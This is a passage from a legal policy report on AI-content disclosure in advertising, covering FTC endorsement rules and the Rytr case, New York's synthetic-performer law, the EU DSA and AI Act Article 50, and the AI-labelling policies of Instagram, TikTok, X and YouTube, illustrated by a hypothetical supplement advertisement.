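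Endorsers may be liable for claims that they know or should know are deceptive, including a false claim to have used the product, and for failing to disclose a tie to the advertiser. An avatar can't be liable, so no one bears this responsibility unless a person or company behind the avatar counts as the endorser or falls into another liable category. In practice, FTC staff usually pursue advertisers and their agencies, and reserve cases against individual endorsers for situations such as when someone repeatedly fails to disclose after a warning.

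Intermediaries include advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers and reputation management companies. They may be liable for their part in creating or spreading endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive. They may also be liable if they distribute advertisements without a necessary disclosure, or hire and direct endorsers who fail to make one.

The FTC does not regard a company as an intermediary if it merely provides production services, without developing the content or knowing directly whether the endorsement is accurate. A studio that only renders a client's finished script as a synthetic advertisement would therefore probably not be an intermediary. An agency that invents the customer, writes the testimonial and generates the video would be one, because it knows the customer is fictional. The EU divides responsibility differently, treating the agency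 as the deployer because it decides how to use the AI system.

### Reposters, platforms and Section 230

Reposting an endorsement can require a new disclosure. If an eye clinic shares a post by a tennis player who has a tie to the clinic, it must disclose the tie again unless the player's disclosure remains clear in the repost. An advertiser that retweets a stranger's praise becomes liable for it, because the retweet makes the praise part of the company's advertising. FTC staff expect employees who share their employer's promotional posts to disclose where they work.

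According to FTC staff, the law covers an endorsement only if it is attributable to the seller. A fan with no connection to the seller can therefore copy a paid testimonial, crop out "#ad" and repost it without breaching the Guides. The advertiser must monitor the endorsers it pays or supplies, but this duty does not naturally extend to strangers. As under the AI Act, there may be no one responsible for restoring the disclosure.

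The Guides do not make platforms responsible for disclosures in other people's posts. Their list of intermediaries does not name platforms. The FTC substituted that list for a general reference to intermediaries after a commenter objected that the general wording could cover companies with no part in the misconduct. A platform could still be liable for its own advertising. If it hired influencers for a client and directed their posts, it would also be acting much like an agency.

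Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act separately prevents courts from treating a platform, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information that another party provided. This would normally defeat a claim that a platform is liable for carrying an influencer's undisclosed advertisement. Because the protection extends to users, it can also cover an ordinary person who reposts the advertisement.

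Section 230 immunity does not cover content that the platform itself creates or helps to develop. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court denied immunity to an advertising network that had taken part in deceptive marketing by its affiliates, some of whom used fake news sites. It is also doubtful whether Section 230 covers the output of a platform's own AI generator, because the platform's software composes that output, even if a user supplies the prompt.

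### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

The FTC has tried once to hold the maker of an AI writing tool liable for helping users deceive, and then reversed itself. Rytr, a small American company, sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, such as drafting emails and product descriptions. From April 2021, these included "Testimonial & Review". A user entered keywords or a product title, chose a tone and a language, and received up to three draft reviews. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited text.

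In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the draft reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied and would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. According to the complaint, as recorded in the Federal Register, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 630 had generated more than 100.

The complaint claimed that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" of deception and that its service was an unfair practice. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In its announcement of the final order, the FTC argued that such a service would pollute the market with fake reviews. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, treated the theory as a departure because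 it targeted a toolmaker for deception that third parties might commit.

Rytr had already withdrawn the function when it settled. The FTC's order, final in December 2024, banned it from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. The ban would have lasted 20 years in most circumstances. The order still allowed Rytr to sell a general writing assistant, which users could ask to write a review.

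Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He compared the case with *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of video recorders liable for copyright infringement because the machines had substantial lawful uses. He also thought that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write raised free-speech problems. Holyoak emphasised that the complaint identified no review that anyone had posted. She saw an honest use for the tool, since a draft might prompt a dog owner to mention whether a shampoo affected shedding, and the owner could correct the draft before posting.

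The FTC's best evidence was the number of reviews users generated. Few honest shoppers have 10,000 purchases to review, and even Holyoak acknowledged that some of the high-volume examples would probably have been fake if used. But the complaint did not establish what users did with the drafts or what Rytr knew about it, and Holyoak noted that it did not specify the period in which users generated them.

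The FTC set aside the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent, on 22 December 2025, according to the date in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Ferguson, now chairman, and Mark Meador were the only commissioners listed on the decision. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the agency's first step under the White House's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

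The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the complaint never described a violation of section 5. It recognises at least three situations in which someone who supplies the means of deception can be liable:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers. The FTC found no allegation that Rytr itself had created such material.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit.
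- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate section 5. The complaint did not connect the high-volume accounts with any such knowledge.

The FTC now believes the unfairness claim failed because the complaint did not show that injury was likely or that any injury would outweigh the tool's benefits.

The reversal makes a case against the maker of a general-purpose generator unlikely under the present policy, but toolmakers are not immune. A company that sold ready-made testimonials from invented customers would be much closer to the situations on the list than Rytr was. No court ruled on the original theory or its rejection, so a future FTC could try again with better evidence. Even a successful case would only make the toolmaker liable for deception, and would not create a general duty to mark AI output like the one Article 50 imposes on providers.

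### Rules on impersonation and fake reviews

The FTC has also tried to regulate suppliers through rules, which are binding, unlike the Guides. In March 2024 it published a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. An earlier version of the rule had a provision on supplying the means of impersonation, but commenters warned that this would make companies liable for customers' frauds they knew nothing about. The FTC removed the provision and proposed a narrower one, under which a supplier would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that customers would use its goods or services for impersonation. The proposal would also have extended the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which matters for voice-cloning tools.

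That extension was still a proposal when Ferguson cited it in his Rytr dissent as evidence that the FTC itself accepted the need for a knowledge test. The proposed test closely resembles the knowledge route in the later Rytr decision, so adopting it would mainly strengthen the available remedies rather than make many more toolmakers liable.

The FTC finalized a rule on fake reviews and testimonials (16 CFR Part 465) in August 2024. MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* notes that the rule's ban on buying fake reviews includes AI-generated ones. The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, after the FTC had announced the Rytr complaint. It forbids businesses to write, create or sell testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. Businesses also may not buy fake reviews, or publish fake testimonials about their own products,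 if they knew or should have known they were fake. Knowing violations can lead to civil penalties of more than $50,000 each.

A seller who invents a customer faces a more serious threat from this rule than from the Guides, because the FTC can seek penalties without first sending a notice. The rule bans deception but does not require AI labels, so a truthful review that someone polished with AI complies without one. Merely hosting consumers' reviews does not breach the ban on buying them.

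### New York's duty to disclose synthetic performers

New York does require advertisers to disclose AI origin, under an amendment to section 396-b of the General Business Law that the governor signed on 11 December 2025, with effect from 9 June 2026. Whoever produces or creates a commercial advertisement must conspicuously disclose that it contains a synthetic performer, if they actually know that it does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

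A synthetic performer is a digitally created figure that gives the impression of a human performance but is not recognisable as any real performer. The law therefore covers invented customers and AI-generated fashion models, but not digital copies of known actors, which the EU's definition of a deepfake would include. It exempts audio advertisements, the use of AI solely to translate a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer is used in the same way in the work.

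The New York duty applies even where nobody is misled about the product. A coat advertisement with an AI-generated model needs a disclosure even if the model is not presented as having worn the coat, while the Guides probably would not require one. Disclosing that the model is synthetic does not make a false testimonial lawful. The New York duty falls on those who make the advertisement, so a platform or broadcaster that only carries it does not have to add the notice. The duty also requires actual knowledge, which may protect a company whose agency never mentioned that the model was generated.

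On the day of the New York signing, the White House issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deceptive practices applies to AI, including when it overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful output. Mondaq's *No More Rytr's Block* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the statement's expected date. The law firm Alston & Bird discusses the order alongside the Rytr reversal.

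Like the Guides, such a policy statement is the agency's interpretation of a statute and cannot by itself repeal a state law. That argument would also fit New York's law poorly, because the law requires the advertiser to add a true statement about the model's output, not to change the output.

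## Platform policies: what Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube ask of creators and do themselves

Platforms have no labelling duty under Article 50 for content they only carry, and the FTC's guides do not make them responsible for disclosures in other people's posts. Even so, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all label AI content, and all but X require users to declare some of it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives them a legal reason to do so in Europe.

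### What the Digital Services Act expects

The DSA's strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, including these four. Articles 34 and 35 require them to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services. These include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public debate, public security, public health or fundamental rights.

Under Article 35(1)(k), platforms can reduce such risks by using "prominent markings" to distinguish generated or manipulated images, audio and video that appreciably resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. They can also give users an easy way to indicate such content themselves. The wording is close to the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, but it does not mention AI. As Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, it therefore also covers convincing fakes made with Photoshop, film-style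 computer graphics or a video game.

The law requires a platform to reduce the risk but lets it choose how. Prominent marking is one of the listed measures it may consider, and whatever it chooses must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. A platform could argue that it had dealt with the risk by removing or demoting deepfakes instead of labelling them. One unlabelled deepfake would not by itself put a platform in breach.

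The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on election risks also recommend that very large platforms clearly label deepfakes and keep the labels on when users re-share them. This is easy when someone uses the app's share button, because the original post appears again with its label, but much harder when someone saves the video and uploads it again, because the platform must first recognise the copy. The 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation commits its signatories, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to warn users about manipulative uses of generative AI and to look for such uses proactively.

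The DSA also requires platforms to enforce their own terms, so a platform that tells users to declare AI content must enforce that rule.

Neither the DSA nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like, how a platform should detect AI content or what it should do about false labels. It is also unclear whether "existing persons" must be real individuals. If so, the invented woman in the supplement video is not covered. Rijsbosch and colleagues use the Commission's broader reading of the AI Act's definition, which covers her. They also report that legal scholars doubt whether a deployer's failure to label a deepfake would oblige the platform to remove it.

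Outsiders cannot easily check how platforms meet the expectation. Platforms must file the reasons for their moderation decisions in a public EU database, but the database has no filter for labelling decisions. Only Instagram's entries allow a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media, and nearly all of those record a removal or demotion.

### The four policies compared

The table's entries for Instagram are current as of early December 2026. The entries for TikTok and X come from Rijsbosch and colleagues, who surveyed the policies and labels in August. They did not record how creators can contest a label on those two platforms, or what TikTok does about missing declarations.

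| | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators must declare | Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio | AI-generated or significantly edited content showing realistic-looking scenes or people | Nothing; the label is optional | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered; AI music that is a video's main focus |
| Triggers for an automatic label | Meta's AI tools; industry-standard signals | TikTok's AI effects; C2PA metadata | Not specified | YouTube's AI tools; C2PA metadata; internal detection |
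| Place of the label | On the post, or only in its description or menu | On the post | On the post | On a Short, below a longer video, or only in the description |
| Source of the label | Creator or platform, after a tap | Creator or platform, in the label's wording | Named only for X's own Grok generator | Sometimes the toolmaker, in the description |
| Correcting a wrong label | Creator asks Meta for a review | Not recorded | Not recorded | Creator changes the declaration, with exceptions |
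| Penalty for not declaring | Loss of recommendations | Not recorded | None, since there is no duty | After repeated failures, a manual label, removal of content or suspension from the revenue-sharing programme |

### What creators must declare

YouTube has the most detailed disclosure rule. Its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. Creators must also declare AI music if it is the main focus of the video.

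In YouTube's examples, creators must declare a realistic AI-generated tornado approaching a real city, but not a person riding a unicorn. They can also use beauty filters, sharpen old footage or have AI write the script without declaring it. Gameplay footage is exempt too, although a game clip that could be mistaken for footage of a real battle would fit the wording of the DSA.

YouTube and Instagram have different rules on synthetic voices. YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose that they cloned their own voice for a voiceover or dub. Meta, which owns Instagram, gives a reel with a realistic AI-generated voiceover as an example of content that needs a label. A cookery teacher who narrates a video with a clone of their own voice and posts it on both platforms may therefore have to disclose the clone on Instagram but not on YouTube.

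TikTok's rule resembles YouTube's but gives creators more ways to comply. Instead of the platform's label, they can use a clear caption, a watermark or a sticker. A caption is easier to miss than a standard label, though a watermark stays in saved copies.

X offers creators a label but doesn't require them to use it. It separately prohibits certain kinds of synthetic and manipulated media. The optional label matches the wording of part of Article 35(1)(k), which refers to a tool that lets users indicate deepfakes but doesn't require them to use it. The label is recent. A UK parliamentary briefing from January 2026, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found no specific AI-labelling measures on X apart from Community Notes, the corrections that users write for one another's posts.

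Until December, Instagram's rule covered realistic video and audio but not still images. Meta's help page gave an image of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label. The omission was strange, because the DSA names images alongside audio and video, and a still picture of an explosion or an arrest can mislead people just as a video can. Instagram could still label an image if its systems found signs of AI, but the uploader did not have to disclose it.

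Meta closed this gap on 2 December 2026, the day the last grace period under Article 50 ended. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the rule now also covers photorealistic still images on Instagram and Facebook if viewers could reasonably mistake them for real ones. Clearly stylised work and minimal AI edits remain exempt. Instagram's stated reason is that people who come across realistic content want to know whether it was made with AI (quoted in Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026).

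These creator rules apply to private users, whom Article 50 leaves out. A teenager who posts a fake video of a politician on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube must disclose that it is AI-generated, and risks a penalty from the platform rather than a fine from a public authority.

Instagram and TikTok base the duty to disclose on what the content is, regardless of who generated it. As worded, their rules also apply to someone who uploads a copy of another person's AI video, even though the uploader may not know there is anything to disclose.

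### How platforms find undeclared AI content

Platforms label AI content themselves when they recognise it, which is easiest when it comes from their own generators. For files from other companies' tools, they mostly rely on metadata rather than judging the image itself, so the generator's provider has to write metadata that the platform can read. Meta acknowledges on its help page that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it.

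Until May 2026, YouTube labelled videos mainly when creators declared that they had used AI. That month, in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, it announced "new internal signals" that look for significant photorealistic use of AI when a creator has not specified whether they used any. The announcement gives no details of how the system works. With internal detection, the platform has to examine the content itself and will sometimes be wrong. But it is the only one of these methods that can catch a realistic AI video when the file carries no marks and the uploader doesn't disclose the use of AI.

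Platforms may use triggers for labelling that they don't name in their policies. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their September test files to the four platforms to see which would be labelled. TikTok labelled an image from Meta's generator that had no C2PA metadata or visible watermark, only the IPTC term for AI-generated media, which is not among TikTok's stated triggers. Instagram even added an AI notice to the Luma image, which had only a visible watermark. X, which names no detection methods, labelled files from Google, OpenAI and Runway as well as from Grok. Providers therefore cannot rely on the published policies to find out which marks platforms will recognise.

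### Where the label appears and what it tells viewers

TikTok and X show all their labels directly on the post. Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs only in the description, where viewers need one or two taps to find them.

YouTube used to display its AI label more prominently only on videos about sensitive subjects such as health or news, according to Quartz (2026). Since May, it has placed the label for photorealistic content directly below the player on ordinary videos and as an overlay on Shorts, its short vertical videos. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content, the disclosure remains in the expanded description.

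Instagram shows a label on the post when the metadata indicates that AI created the content, but when it indicates that AI only modified the content, viewers must open a menu to find out. The IPTC terms already separate these two cases, so the term a provider chooses can determine whether viewers see a label. Some Instagram posts have no visible label but include the words "Likely made with AI" in the description.

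The source of a label matters because a creator's admission is stronger evidence than a platform's guess. TikTok's label reads "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the creator declared the content and "Contains AI-generated media" when TikTok added the label. Instagram shows the source after a tap. YouTube does not show whether the creator or YouTube added the label, although the description may name the toolmaker, as in "Info from OpenAI". X's ordinary label, "Made with AI", is not clickable and has no explanation, but X uses a separate label for content from Grok.

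Very few people see information that they have to tap a label to read. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than a trillion views of the "AI info" label on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, and more than 60 million actions such as clicking on it, or about six actions for every 100,000 views. Meta counted a view whenever the app displayed the label, whether or not anyone noticed it, so the rate among people who noticed it would be higher.

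### The Oversight Board and the "Made with AI" label

Meta's present system began with a video that involved no AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter. The clip looped one moment to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up, and a user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

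The Board agreed that the clip did not violate Meta's manipulated media policy, which applied only to alterations made with AI. According to Meta, the Board recommended in February 2024 that the company label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it, attach the label to the media itself and apply it to every identical copy on Meta's platforms. This goes further than a creator's duty to declare. If Meta follows the recommendation, it can use one declaration or detection to label all the copies on its services, including those reposted by people who don't know the video's origin. The recommendation does not cover copies on other companies' platforms.

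Meta began labelling a wider range of content "Made with AI" in May 2024. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) explains that many tools in Adobe Photoshop could trigger it even if AI had left 99% or more of the picture untouched. Meta was reading the metadata correctly, but the label implied much more AI use than the metadata showed. A photographer who had used AI to tidy up a corner of a wedding picture seemed to have generated the whole picture.

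Meta changed the wording to "AI info" within weeks. In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study for the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, Meta explains that the new words were meant to cover content either made or edited with AI. The vaguer wording avoided a false statement. In September 2024, Meta announced another adjustment, which PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes as penalising photographers less for using an AI feature to adjust a real photo. By 2026, Meta kept the information about AI edits in the menu.

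This solution has a drawback, because a small edit, such as adding a weapon to a real person's hand, can change what a picture means. If the metadata records an edit and the uploader declares nothing, viewers may see no label on the post. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 treat inserting an object that changes a picture's meaning as more than a standard edit.

The Board criticized Meta over deepfake disclosure while Instagram was testing a new label for AI creators in 2026, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*.

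### Penalties and corrections

YouTube and Instagram handle disputed labels in almost opposite ways. On YouTube, a creator who disagrees with the internal detection system can change the disclosure by selecting "No" in the AI question. Creators can use this option to correct a mistake quickly, but also to hide their use of AI. Those who consistently fail to disclose risk a manual label they cannot remove, and eventually the removal of their content or suspension from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which they earn money.

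Creators also cannot remove labels from content made with YouTube's own AI tools or from content with C2PA metadata. YouTube's policy page states the C2PA rule without qualification, but its May announcement limited the rule to metadata indicating "fully generative AI". The narrower version makes more sense, because cameras can also write C2PA metadata into genuine recordings.

Meta will notify Instagram creators when it limits the reach of their undeclared AI content, according to a company explanation quoted in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It can exclude the post from Instagram's Explore section, suggested reels and feed recommendations, so that perhaps only existing followers see it. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. To restore a post's eligibility for recommendations, the creator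 can declare the AI content or ask for a review.

These penalties make false detections more harmful. In 2024, a wrong label embarrassed the photographer, but now it may also cut off most of the picture's potential audience until Meta completes a review. Photographers can make the picture eligible again by falsely declaring it AI-generated, and some may well prefer this to waiting, since Meta promises that the label itself does not reduce reach. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson expects that wider enforcement could produce more false positives.

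Meta may notify creators before they publish if its systems detect signs of AI, which gives those who forgot the label a chance to add it. Meta does not promise to detect all AI content, and it penalizes only what it detects, so a seller who removes the metadata and avoids detection faces no penalty.

Instagram had already taken a similar approach to whole accounts. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, it launched an optional "AI creator" label in May 2026 and told users that adopting it would not affect recommendations. On 31 August it announced a new name, "AI-generated profile", for accounts that feature an entirely AI-generated person. Outlook Business' *Instagram’s New AI Rule* reports that such accounts can now lose recommendations if they do not disclose this.

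An account-level label suits virtual influencers, since people who follow a synthetic person may not think to check individual posts. It is less useful for the supplement company's video if the company posts it from its own business account, because the company doesn't present that account as belonging to the woman in the kitchen.

### Advertisements and paid partnerships

Meta has separate AI labelling rules for paid advertisements. When an advertiser uses Meta's own generative features to create or materially edit an image, Meta itself adds an "AI info" label. Generating a new background counts as a material edit. The label may appear at the top of the advertisement or only in its menu, where viewers may not see it.

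YouTube requires creators to disclose AI-generated material in some promotional content, and gives the example of AI-generated footage of a surfer in Maui for a travel promotion. If the travel company pays an influencer, the influencer must disclose the payment separately.

### Beyond the four largest platforms

Many smaller platforms have no labelling policy. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the published rules of 40 popular platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, SoundCloud, Stack Overflow and Pornhub. They collected 2,518 web pages between April and June 2025 and analysed 431 relevant passages. Most of the team works at the University of Chicago, and one works at Google, which owns YouTube.

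Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly addressed AI-generated content. The rest relied on general rules that made no distinction between AI and other content. Gao and colleagues sorted the platforms' measures into six groups:

- applying existing content rules to AI material;
- disclosing or labelling it;
- adding restrictions specific to AI;
- limiting how people can earn money from it;
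- putting safeguards on the platform's own AI tools;
- helping users to understand AI content and control how much of it they see.

According to a summary of the results by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only 18 of the 40 platforms had labelling measures, and only a minority described how they identified AI content. Disclosure requirements for creators varied widely. Platforms for creative work and knowledge-sharing were more likely to address ownership and payment.

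The study covers what platforms published, which may differ from what they did, and some of the policies will have changed since mid-2025. X's labels, for example, are newer. The 22 platforms without labelling measures matter for disclosure, even if each is less important than Instagram, because a user can save a labelled video from TikTok and upload it to one of them, where nobody asks the uploader about AI and the platform may have no label to show.

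## One advertisement followed through the three sets of rules

The sleep-supplement video shows how the three sets of rules fit together. Suppose the company, which sells in the EU and the United States, orders the video from an agency in December 2026. The company lets the agency use AI for the people but not for the bottle, and it approves the final cut. The agency uses a commercial video generator to create the satisfied customer in her kitchen. An influencer posts the clip on TikTok for a fee. An unpaid fan then downloads it and posts it on Instagram.

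### From the order to the repost

The generator's provider must mark the file and make a detector available, whatever the clip is for. The FTC expects no disclosure from the provider of a general-purpose tool.

The agency is a deployer because it chose the generator and decided how to use it, so it must label the clip if the clip is a deepfake. *Labelling of Advertising Content Generated or Manipulated by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from ARPP, the French advertising industry's self-regulator, reduces the labelling decision to three questions. Did AI do more than minor technical work? Does the result show something that exists or plausibly could? Is it likely to influence what consumers believe about its authenticity? For the woman in the kitchen, all three answers are yes. If she were only an AI-generated passer-by in a street scene, the agency could probably leave her unlabelled,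 since ARPP thinks background figures generally don't affect how consumers see the message.

The lighter rule for creative works is unlikely to help the agency. The European Commission excludes a very similar case, a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it. *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, concludes that even an avant-garde style would make no difference. The firm also thinks that an advertisement with both creative and informative elements needs the standard label only if the informative part predominates. That reading is too generous, because the Commission wants the informative character to prevail "always".

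The caption may need its own label. Article 50 does not normally cover AI-written advertising copy, but copy that makes health claims can count as text on a matter of public interest. Gleiss Lutz gives the example of AI-generated health claims for a dietary supplement. The exemption for reviewed text can remove the need for this second label, but not if the agency then has AI rewrite the approved text.

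The supplement company may also be a deployer, because it set the rules for AI use and approved the result. *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, argues that a client who does both can share authority over the system with the agency that picks the tools. The firm advises clients and agencies to agree in their contract who will add the label.

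Under the FTC's guidance, the main problem is the false testimonial. Both the company and the agency can be liable for it, and neither an AI label nor disclosure of the influencer's fee is sure to protect them. Gleiss Lutz similarly notes that, under European consumer law, a celebrity testimonial with a correct AI label can still be unfair if it leaves the impression of a genuine endorsement. The advertisement could therefore be illegal even if everyone in the chain made every required disclosure.

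The influencer has no duty under Article 50, despite being paid, because they took no part in the decision to use AI. They would have one if they used AI to appear beside the woman in the clip. The agency can show its label to the influencer's audience by having the influencer use TikTok's labelling tool, which the European Commission accepts if the resulting label is clear. The influencer's own duties come from the FTC, which expects a clear disclosure of the fee, preferably in the video itself, and from TikTok, which requires a declaration that the clip is AI-generated.

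The fan has not used AI and has no connection to the seller, so neither Article 50 nor the FTC's guidance applies. Instagram's policy does, though the fan can comply only if they know the woman is synthetic.

Under EU law, the European Commission counts "first exposure" separately for each viewer, so a label shown on TikTok doesn't count for the fan's followers who first see the clip on Instagram. The agency only has to plan for the audience it can reasonably foresee. But if its campaign asks fans to share the clip, it could hardly call reposts unforeseeable, and a label embedded in the picture is safer than one that TikTok displays on top.

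| Party | Article 50 | FTC guidance | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's provider | Mark the file and offer a detector | No disclosure duty for a general-purpose tool | None |
| Supplement company | Label the clip if it shared control over the use of AI | Avoid the false testimonial; make sure the influencer discloses the fee | None, unless it posts the clip |
| Agency | Label the clip and take steps to keep the label visible to the foreseeable audience | Avoid creating or spreading a testimonial it knows is false; make sure influencers it directs disclose the fee | None, unless it posts the clip |
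| Influencer | None | Disclose the fee; avoid claims they know or should know are deceptive | Declare the AI content to TikTok |
| TikTok | None for carrying the clip | None for carrying the clip | Labels the clip if it finds C2PA metadata |
| Fan | None | None | Declare the AI content to Instagram |
| Instagram | None for carrying the clip | None for carrying the clip | Labels the clip if it finds AI signals; can limit its reach if nobody declared it |

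TikTok's and Instagram's duty to reduce systemic risks under the DSA does not oblige them to label this particular clip.

### Six changes to the facts

**No instructions on AI.** If the company ordered a thirty-second advertisement and left the method to the agency, the company is not a deployer. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) highlights this point as of interest to advertisers. The agency still has to label the clip, and under the FTC's guidance the company remains responsible for its own advertising.

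The case is harder if the company removes the agency's label and posts the clip itself. ARPP ties deployer status partly to decisions about how to use or disseminate the results, which could make the company a deployer. The European Commission likewise includes a system's outputs in its definition of authority, but its example of a company that merely commissions an advertisement suggests that the company would not be a deployer.

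**Content from outside the EU.** If the agency is in Chicago and the campaign is on the open internet, the agency has the same labelling duty as one in Paris. Lewis Silkin thinks the Act probably wouldn't cover a campaign aimed only at the UK that reaches a few people in the EU because somebody shared it on WhatsApp. In cases between these two, somebody usually has a duty, but it may be hard to enforce, for example by fining a fraudulent seller who has a disposable account and no assets in Europe.

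Enforcement has been slow to start inside the EU too. On 3 August 2026, the day after Article 50 took effect, France had not yet formally designated its enforcement authorities, according to ARPP. Gleiss Lutz reported that Germany's implementing law was still in the legislative process. Gleiss Lutz expects that competitors and consumer organisations may also go to court, and the law firm Heuking (2026) argues that Article 50's labelling duties probably count as rules of market conduct under German unfair-competition law. A German agency may therefore face a greater legal risk from a rival supplement maker in Munich than from the regulator.

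Suppose the fan generated the clip with a phone app, out of enthusiasm for the supplement. The personal-use exemption then means that nobody has a legal duty to label it. According to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, the Commission's May draft denied this exemption to publicly available deepfakes that could affect matters of public interest. The final guidelines contain no such limit. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* places responsibility for these clips with the platform, but that overstates what the DSA requires for any single post.

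The exemption would also let a seller like the supplement company share a fan's clip without becoming a deployer, although under the FTC's guidance the clip would then be part of the seller's advertising. A company that ran a contest for the best AI testimonial would find it harder to argue that it had no say in how fans used AI.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Article 50 still applies to a generating system with an open-source licence, so anyone who publishes a ready-to-use video generator has to build in marking. But the European Commission only encourages makers to add marks to models and other components that are not complete AI systems. An agency that builds its own generator from such components has to both mark and label. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI transparency rules* describes this double role for agencies with in-house tools.

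It is unclear whether a hobbyist who does the same has a duty to mark. The personal-use exemption removes only deployers' duties, so on a literal reading a hobbyist who puts a home-built system into service might be a provider with that duty. The Commission's passage on open source does not settle this, and no authority could realistically check. For a ready-made open-source generator, somebody does have a duty to mark, but it is hard to enforce because users can often remove the marking code. When a private user starts from bare model weights, there may in effect be nobody with that duty. The supplement company's agency would still have to label its advertisement, whichever model it used.

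**An unpaid political clip.** In this version, the clip promotes a candidate instead of the supplement, and an invented voter replaces the woman. A political party must label the clip if it makes the clip itself or if its volunteers make it under its authority. A supporter who acts alone falls under the personal-use exemption. The FTC's guidance does not cover political advertisements.

The EU has separate transparency rules for political advertising, which can apply even without payment. BVDW's *Implementation of the TTPA regulation* (2026), from Germany's digital-industry association, explains that they cover messages that parties prepare with their own employees or members. They also cover coordinated campaigns under a contract, even if nobody pays for each post. But the rules mainly require disclosure of who is behind an advertisement, not whether AI made it. In the lone supporter's case,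 nobody has a legal duty to label the clip as AI-generated.

**A cropped label.** Suppose the agency put "AI-generated" in the corner of the video and the fan cropped it out. Cropping is not use of an AI system, so Article 50 still does not apply to the fan. The FTC's guidance does not apply to the fan either, and the agency has already met its duty to disclose. Article 50 might apply to a business that used AI to paint over the label, since it would be manipulating a deepfake with an AI system under its own authority. With ordinary cropping, nobody has a legal duty to restore the label, and only Instagram's policy requires the fan to disclose that the video is AI-generated.

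If the clip showed a real celebrity, that person could object under data protection law or the law on personal images, no matter who had reposted it. The woman in this clip is invented, so she has no such rights, and nobody else has quite the same reason to complain.

### What legal scholars criticise

Much of the scholarship concerns the word "existing" in the Act's definition of a deepfake, because a narrow reading would exclude the invented woman in the kitchen. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Łabuz, in a 2025 article, argues for a broader reading based on the Act's purpose and its place among other laws. The Commission reaches the same result in its guidelines, but the Court of Justice could still adopt the narrow reading.

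The boundary between editing and manipulation causes similar problems. Meding and Sorge address it in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2025). Rijsbosch and colleagues cite that paper and earlier work by Łabuz for criticism of the rules' wording, scope and openness to circumvention. Suppose the supplement company films a real customer and uses AI to remove the shadows under her eyes. The European Commission lists cosmetic adjustments among the changes that may be too minor to create a deepfake. But in an advertisement for a supplement that promises better sleep, the shadows are evidence of whether the product works, so removing them could mislead buyers.

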